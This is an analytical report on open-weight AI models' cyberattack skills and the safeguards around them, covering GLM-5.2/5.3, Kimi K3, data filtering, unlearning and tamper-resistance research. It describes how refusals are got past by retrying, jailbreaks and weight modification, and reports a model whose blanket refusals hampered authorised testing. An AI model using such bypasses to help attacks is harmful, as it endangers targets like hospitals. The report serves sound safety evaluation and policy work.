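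A developer has full control only before it publishes the weights. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

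A delay gives the developer time to find problems and to cancel the release if they are bad enough. It also gives the selected partners a head start. But two weeks is short compared with the patch gap, and the hospital in the invented example wouldn't have serviced its scanner in that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic.

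### How unmodified models responded in tests

AISI encountered few refusals when it tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need expert knowledge. It also had them attack simulated company networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the task a few times. AISI was measuring skill, so it treated refusals as an obstacle and did not calculate how often they occurred.

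Repeating a request is riskier on a hosted service, because the operator can notice a user who keeps trying. On a private machine, retrying takes only computing time. If a model refused a task half the time, independently on each attempt, four attempts would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.5⁴). A model that refuses often but not always therefore gives little protection against someone who has the weights.

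CAISI measured refusals with two kinds of request and got very different results. It wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

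CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a set of tests developed at Carnegie Mellon University from real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The testers counted how many messages the model completed, up to a limit of 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

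These tasks are similar to the request about the hospital's scanner, which Fable 5's classifier blocks whatever its purpose. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without a classifier to match what a person would get by running the weights without adding anything. The model's trained refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user admits to a bad purpose.

Ten tasks are a small sample, because a model that refused one such task in four would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. But SaferAI, another non-profit that studies AI risks, got a similar result with different tests. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber tests on it.

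SaferAI's result appears to conflict with GLM-5.2's refusal of most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, probably because the wording differed. CAISI made the malicious purpose of its requests obvious, whereas a test of technical skill usually just presents a problem to solve. The two organisations also used the model in different settings. According to ZURB, a design company, SaferAI reached GLM-5.2 through its API, the interface through which other programs use a hosted model. If that is right, the hosted service did not stop the tasks either.

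The contrast with Opus 4.7 shows more about what users can get from each product than about refusal training, because Anthropic can add checks around its model, and SaferAI's result doesn't separate the effect of those checks from the model's own refusals. A model that refuses nearly every security task is also of little use to the tester the hospital hired.

UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model than the one FAR.AI tested, on 41 exploit-development tasks and in ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work. The testers switched off the outer safeguards of the US comparison models to compare skill, so the test doesn't show how much more those models would have blocked in ordinary use.

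The testers probably used Kimi K3 as a hosted model, because they first published their results on 23 July 2026 and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. If so, the missing protection had nothing to do with open weights, unless Moonshot had relaxed its safeguards for the testers.

### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over its safeguards

Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company designed these measures to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity or authorised testing. It also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions.

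Refusal training is the only one of these measures that is part of the weights. Z.AI can screen, monitor and verify users of its own service, but not people who run private copies. The company probably could not reserve the sensitive functions for verified users after publication unless it had left them out of the published model. Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not leave them out, since the published model could build complete exploits.

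In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not succeed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards".

The range from 64% to 100% covers both unmodified and modified versions of the model. Vonk explains that GLM-5.3 refused when the researchers asked it outright to attack a critical system, and that they then tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each:

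| What the technique requires | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages to the model | 32 of 50 runs (64%) | Refused |
| Control over how the model runs | 46 of 50 runs (92%) | Not possible through Anthropic's interface |
| Changed weights | 50 of 50 runs (100%) | Not possible, because outsiders don't have the weights |

Claude's good result therefore shows resistance to only one technique. The other two failed because Anthropic doesn't give users the access they require. Attackers would face the same restriction, so it is a real protection, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusal training would hold up better if someone had the weights.

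Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to change GLM-5.3's weights. Before the change, the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. Given the original refusal rate, "without meaningful safeguards" seems too strong a description of the model Z.AI published. Its refusals worked on people who asked directly, but often failed against people who made a small effort to get around them.

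Anthropic sells access to hosted models and competes with Z.AI, whose models are cheaper. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points to substantial commercial interests in the wider dispute, in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Anthropic's choice of tests and its wording therefore deserve some caution. But CAISI, which has no model to sell, had already found that GLM-5.2 would develop exploits without refusing, and FAR.AI later found an even larger gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro's responses to direct requests and its responses to a simple bypass.

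### When there is little left to remove

Changing a model's weights to remove refusals can make a large difference if the model refuses firmly, but makes little difference if it already complies. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, so changing its weights could not have made it more willing to do them. For GLM-5.3, changing the weights produced only four more successful runs out of 50 than controlling how the model runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

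Altering GLM-5.3 had its largest effect on clearly harmful requests, where refusals fell from over 90% to 12% or less. This matters more for people who ask outright and would give up if refused than for competent attackers, who can ask for the same exploit without mentioning that they plan to hold a hospital to ransom.

An investigator who learns that an attacker used an open-weight model can't assume that anyone had modified it, and a count of altered models would miss attackers who use the original. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model, because it did not test altered versions. The original GLM-5.2 already complied every time on exploit development, so an altered version could not have scored worse there.

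Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Judging by their own figures, publishing the weights of such a skilled model was probably the larger cause. Stronger refusal training would still have been worthwhile, because it would have stopped more of the people who use the model unmodified. But a group that could pay $4,400 could have removed that training, and according to Vonk an experienced team could do so for about $1,200. Others would not have had to pay even that, because modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

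A developer that controls access to its model can still safeguard it poorly. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least fix their services for every user. Z.AI can do the same for people who use GLM-5.2 through its own service, where it could block requests for exploits without changing the weights.

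## Safeguards built to survive modification

People who modify a model can undo its refusal training with little loss of skill, so a safeguard might last longer if it limited the harmful skill itself. The developer would publish a model that lacks that skill, or one that would need extensive retraining to acquire it. Someone who removed that model's refusals and asked for an exploit for the hospital's scanner would get code that didn't work.

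According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal take too much effort. Researchers usually measure that effort in training steps. In each step, a computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly. Researchers also count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to show how much text the attacker needed.

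### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. A developer can keep knowledge of a subject out of the model by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. The weights then never contain that knowledge, so anyone who modifies the model has nothing to uncover and must teach it the subject from scratch.

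*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford, used published science on subjects such as virus genetics as a stand-in for dangerous instructions.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Over 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stayed in. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then judge the rest by their content, for instance keeping a news story about food poisoning but removing a paper on modifying viruses. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

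The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had caught, which removed 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller, more specialised final collection used at the end of training. For a milder version, the team ran the classifier on the final collection and removed about 5% of it.

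The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and asked a second set of questions without showing the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second set, but they matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

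The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models on the sensitive documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant to the end. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

The filtered models' advantage was even clearer when the further training was harmless. Training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the best earlier defences, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive biology. An organisation that adapted a filtered model to its own documents on other subjects would therefore be unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

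### Where filtering fails

The 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000 to produce, even though the material was fairly harmless. An attacker would need expert help to assemble a dangerous set. If that is right, filtering protects mainly against people who don't already have good sources of such text.

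A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and tested the filtered models with and without the summaries. The models answered well when they had the summaries. A person could therefore restore some of the missing knowledge by connecting a filtered model to a search engine, without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds less in this case because the person could read the search results directly. That is fair for a single fact, but a model that can combine fifty papers still saves its user a lot of work.

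Combining filtering with an earlier defence stopped the models from using the supplied summaries. But no combination worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering training data seems to create lasting safeguards against harmful knowledge but not against harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with those for models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist retraining any better than unfiltered ones. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn it, whereas a model can become rude or willing to help with a crime without training on any particular document.

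The experiment also differed from real use of a current product. The models were small by today's standards and had not been trained to hold conversations or use tools, and multiple-choice questions test recall, whereas building a weapon takes much more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study in which filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish, since developers seldom publish how much data they filtered or how.

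### Training a skill out again

Filtering training data can't change a model that has already been trained, but unlearning can. The developer supplies two collections of text, one covering what the model should lose and one covering what it should keep.

Circuit breaking, the main earlier defence in the *Deep Ignorance* comparison, works on the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates between receiving a question and producing an answer. Training keeps these activations the same for texts in the "keep" collection. For texts in the "lose" collection, it pushes them at right angles to their original direction, so the later layers can no longer use them to answer a question about a dangerous virus, for example.

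On an unmodified model, this works about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on those without answer options. It also stopped models from using harmful text that a user supplied, which filtering can't do.

Safeguards added late in training break down under further training. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes the usual effect of such late training as a "wrapper", a thin layer over abilities that remain in the model and return quickly. The encyclopedia result fits this description well. Those articles can't have taught the model the sensitive biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model, and a small change to the weights was enough to make it accessible again.

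Developers would like to remove a skill from the weights as cleanly as modifiers remove refusals. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) searched the research literature and found no comparable edit that removes a chosen skill without wrecking the model. Refusals seem easier than skills to separate from everything else a model does.

### Training against expected tampering

A developer can also rehearse the attack. During training, it simulates the changes a modifier might make, measures how harmful the altered model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same changes would achieve less. It also has to keep the model useful. In a simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

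U(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

Here U measures how much ordinary usefulness the model has lost, A(θ) is the model after the simulated tampering, and H measures how harmful that model is. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance to tampering.

The weak point is A, the set of simulated attacks, because it contains only the tampering that the developer thought of and had the resources to simulate. Each simulated attack has to be short, since the developer repeats the simulation throughout training. Someone modifying the model can choose another method, or use the expected one for longer.

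Inventors of such defences have often reported that their work withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* calls for the same caution because it also comes from the people who built the models, although they used a longer attack than earlier work had.

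Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to the same nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated an honest user who trains a model on harmless data, and others imitated a person who deliberately removes its safeguards. Five of the models were versions of one Llama 3 model that other research groups had strengthened, each with a different defence. The defences included circuit breaking and several kinds of rehearsed attack.

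The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and type of tampering. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the results would have been hard to interpret, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request but give useless answers. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

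None of the 21 models resisted every kind of tampering. Each scored above 0.74 under at least one kind, including the five with added defences. The modifier therefore got a compliant model that kept at least nine-tenths of its general ability. A defence that stops some methods may still make an attacker fail several times before one works, which could put off an impatient amateur. It would not stop anyone who tests methods systematically, as the researchers did.

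Some defences also make the model worse for all its users. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, one of the best-known rehearsal methods, out of their comparison because it is expensive and hard to run reliably. In earlier tests, it had made models less fluent and damaged unrelated skills, while giving them little protection against further training.

Ordinary training choices did not reliably protect models either. Hossain and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained with versions that their developers had trained further. The further training seemed to increase tamper resistance in one family and reduce it in the other.

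*TamperBench* tests whether a model still refuses, so it doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* result. A filtered model could lose all its refusals and score badly on such a test while still lacking the facts that would make its answers dangerous.

### Wrong answers after tampering

If modifiers can always remove a model's refusals, a developer might try teaching the model false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having a language model rewrite their sensitive biology documents with errors, then mixing the false versions into the last stage of training. It didn't help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, possibly because learning the vocabulary helped the models guess.

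Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, took a more targeted approach. The published model behaves normally, but if someone strips out its refusals, it gives fluent answers that contain a critical mistake. To build it, the developer removes the refusals from a private copy, collects the harmful answers, and changes one critical detail in each, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of two steps. The developer then trains the model to produce the falsified answers while a simulated attack is switched on, and to behave as before while the attack is off. This training has the same structure as the formula above, except that H now penalises correct harmful answers.

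Russinovich showed that training can tie a behaviour to an attack by training a model to write a meaningless marker. When training included a simulated attack, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. Without the simulation, it wrote the marker in 78% of answers before the attack and almost never afterwards.

Russinovich tested the full defence on eight models using requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the criteria set in advance. After the attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw. Undefended models also make mistakes, but 27 to 84 percentage points less often.

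An attacker can recover some correct answers by asking many times. With 64 answers per question and a vote on each detail, the attacker got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions put to one model, and for a considerably higher share with some other models. When the attacker could check each answer, the figure for the first model rose to 41.7%. The defence is useless if an undefended version of the same model is already public. It also does nothing against a jailbreak, because it takes effect only when someone changes the weights.

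The idea depends on mistakes causing serious setbacks. Someone who follows a false chemical procedure loses time and materials and may not learn which step was wrong. Software is much faster to check. An attacker who receives a faulty exploit for the image library can run it on a private copy and see within seconds that it fails. If 90% of the exploits were faulty, independently of one another, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one that worked, and a program could make that many overnight.

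People who modify the model for legitimate reasons, such as a penetration tester who removes the refusals to do authorised work, would also get the falsified answers. A falsified chemistry procedure can itself endanger whoever follows it. Russinovich acknowledges that safe use would need closer control over the content of the false answers than the experiments achieved.

### Can filtering work for cyberattack skills?

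Filtering suits biology because the dangerous facts appear in relatively few documents, and a model can do most tasks without them. The boundary is much less clear in cybersecurity, because a model finds flaws with the same skills a programmer uses to fix a crash. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would remove much of what makes a coding assistant useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists cybersecurity as a case where it is unknown whether filtering can separate offense from defense.

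In October 2026 Moonshot AI published a rare measurement on a large current model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning the company trained an existing model much further. The training mainly emphasized reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

According to Moonshot's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both for the open-weight version and kept the general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*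 (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

The company then tested versions trained with and without the removed data. The tasks came from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with its usual protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of the older Kimi K3 and a rival open-weight model.

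| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

The last column is an inference. Twenty-one is the smallest number of tasks that could produce all four percentages, although a multiple of 21 would fit too. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with filtering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The jump from Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance.

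Even taken at face value, the effect of the filtering is small. The later training raised Kimi K3's score by 57 percentage points with the security data and by 48 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the data that Moonshot removed. General coding practice probably accounts for most of it. Some may come from security material that the filter missed, and some from what Kimi K3 had already learned in pretraining, which filtering later data couldn't remove.

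The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so the removal probably did little harm to its ordinary programming skill. The result also suggests that the filter achieved so little because Moonshot removed only what it could separate from ordinary programming.

The result looks better by the company's own standard. On this test, the version with the security data would have been ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the released version was slightly behind it. Moonshot also says the released model is behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. A developer that mainly wants to limit the marginal risk of a release could be satisfied with that, although the version with the security data would have led DeepSeek's model by just one task out of 21.

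A later outside test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that AISI uses to test attack skill. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Mythos 5 was no longer the strongest hosted model by then, so Moonshot had kept to its aim of not extending the frontier. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users, while anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering, but it shows that a filtered model can still be highly skilled at cyberattacks.

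Unlike the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, Moonshot's compared two versions as the company had trained them. It doesn't measure tamper resistance, which would require training the released version further on security data and recording how quickly its score recovered. The unfiltered version does give a hint, since it started from the same Kimi K3 and reached 90.5%, so the underlying model can clearly learn what the released one lacks. An attacker might not bother with further training, since the released model already solves four tasks in five.

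### What later training can add

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can change after pretraining. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which has about 700 billion parameters. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the company attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic training environments, artificial settings where a model practises tasks. Z.AI says the new cybersecurity skill emerged during this training. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

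If Z.AI had filtered the pretraining data for that base model as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs, GLM-5.2 would have started out knowing less about past attacks and common types of flaw. The later training would still have given its successor practice at reading code, running it and learning from the results, and that practice seems to be the source of the new skill. A filter that covers only early training therefore misses the stage in which two of the strongest open-weight models made their largest known gains in cyberattack skill.

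Filtering the pretraining data could still make later training more expensive, even if it didn't prevent the result. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already manages to do occasionally, and a model that had never read about memory errors might succeed so rarely that it learned slowly or not at all. Z.AI's account can't settle this, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same pretraining. A proper test would compare two base models, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, after the same later training.

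Filtering the later training data as well closes one gap, but when Moonshot did this, most of the new skill appeared anyway. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. For exploit development, it appears they can, at least once a model is good enough at programming in general.

The developer also cannot control how others train the model after release. In the biology experiment, the researchers hoped that a lack of suitable documents would limit attackers. Training material is easier to obtain in cybersecurity, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked, and every published patch points to a real flaw that could serve as an exercise. Someone modifying a model can therefore create practice material instead of collecting it from experts.

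The computing power is harder to get. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of tasks and rebuilt much of its training system to do it. An ordinary criminal group couldn't repeat that, but another AI company or a well-funded state agency could train for the security tasks alone. If it published the result, everyone else could get the skill by downloading it.

For N-days, an attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the patch already points to the mistake. Giving the model the old and new versions of the image library serves the same purpose as giving it the summary of a biology paper. The model still needs enough programming skill to use what it reads, which is the skill developers are least willing to remove.

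O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning implies that filtering training data should hinder the parts of a cyberattack that depend on rare documents more than those a model can learn by practice. The inner workings of a particular power station controller might be an example, since few texts describe them and someone modifying a model couldn't have the model practise on the equipment without owning it. But an attacker who had the manual could still give it to the model.

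## How skilled open-weight models are at cyberattack, and how far they trail hosted ones

The danger of removing a model's safeguards depends on how skilled the model is at cyberattack. A model that writes faulty exploits for a hospital's scanner is of little use to a criminal, but one that writes a working exploit and then moves through the hospital's network could stop the hospital from treating patients. Most public evidence of how skilled open-weight models are comes from four kinds of test, each covering a different part of an attack.

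### What the tests measure

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Use one skill, such as reverse engineering, to retrieve a hidden "flag" | Joining dozens of steps across many machines |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in real software | Whether an attacker could do anything useful with the flaw |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into control of the program | The browser's other protections, and flaws nobody has found yet |
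| Cyber ranges | Attack a simulated company network, starting with some access to it | Active defenders, and usually any penalty for setting off an alarm |

Short tasks are the oldest of these tests, and hosted models can now complete most of them. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

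CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a flaw someone has already found, though news reports usually describe it as a test of finding flaws. For the image library, that would mean making a malformed image that crashes the photo editor. A crash is weak evidence of a serious flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the original CyberGym paper, in which people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine zero-days, or about one in 84.

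*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in developing an exploit. Its 41 tasks use flaws that Chrome's developers have already fixed. The test checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers from T5 (lowest) to T1 (highest). The lower tiers cover reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. At T3, a model can read and change memory inside the sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's objects. At T2 it has escaped the sandbox, and at T1 it controls what the program does next, up to running any code the attacker chooses. Programs score the results and rearrange the memory between checks so that an exploit can't succeed by relying on one memorised address.

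A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI planted a route for the attacker to find.

The most important difference from a real attack is that nobody defends the range's network. A model can guess passwords or scan every machine there without consequences. In a hospital with a security team, either action might set off an alarm, and someone could disconnect the machine or lock the account. AISI therefore concludes only that models that finish the range can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have access. Many organisations fit that description, including many with no security staff.

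### The capability lag in July 2026

AISI measured the lag by finding the hosted model whose results were closest to a new open-weight model's and counting the months between their releases. Its July study gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro five attempts at the 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, which normally requires someone with over ten years' experience, and 43 were at the two lowest levels.

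On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading hosted models of four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels, so the many easier tasks don't explain the result. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hosted models at cyberattack even when it was new.

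AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month figure is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the range.

AISI considers the range result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The range result also doesn't show why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their skill slightly.

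CAISI (2026) also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. The security research company Irregular ran the model on its own computers for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model showed technical depth comparable to that of Opus 4.6 on short tasks but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, often getting through the early stages and then failing to build on them. Irregular attributes the gap mainly to long chains of dependent steps, which fits GLM-5.2's performance on AISI's range.

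By June, though, the best hosted models were well ahead of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had measured. A four-month lag means that GLM-5.2 had caught up with a hosted model released four months earlier. AISI warned that the lag couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

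### What an attempt costs

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI used other companies' hosting for the open-weight models, so it may have paid different prices.

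An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. Failed runs are also riskier on a real network than on a cyber range, because each one gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. An attacker building an exploit on a private copy of the software avoids that risk.

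### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens per run:

| Model | Type | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June 2026 | 11 |
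| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 17 |
| Leading US models at the time of the Kimi K3 test | Hosted | By July 2026 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 had caught up with a hosted model from five months earlier in the average number of steps completed. It also finished the whole range in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only about three months later. By then, the two most reliable hosted models were finishing the range in six and seven of ten attempts. The test results can therefore support a lag of about three months based on the best run, or five months based on the average.

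Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The top US models achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap in August. Fasano and colleagues note that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own tests for Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close.

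A Japanese government body reached a similar result independently. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK's AISI, gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each ExploitBench task. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Tasks at T1 | Tasks at T3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
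| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was higher, about 9.8, because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task. On this test, a model that anyone can download is now better at building exploits than Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic falls back to when a cybersecurity request is flagged. An attacker therefore has less reason to use Opus 4.8, which makes the fallback less of a risk than it was in June.

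GLM-5.3 still seems to be some way behind Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 did so on seven in the Japanese test. Mythos Preview had several attempts at each task, which explains some of the difference.

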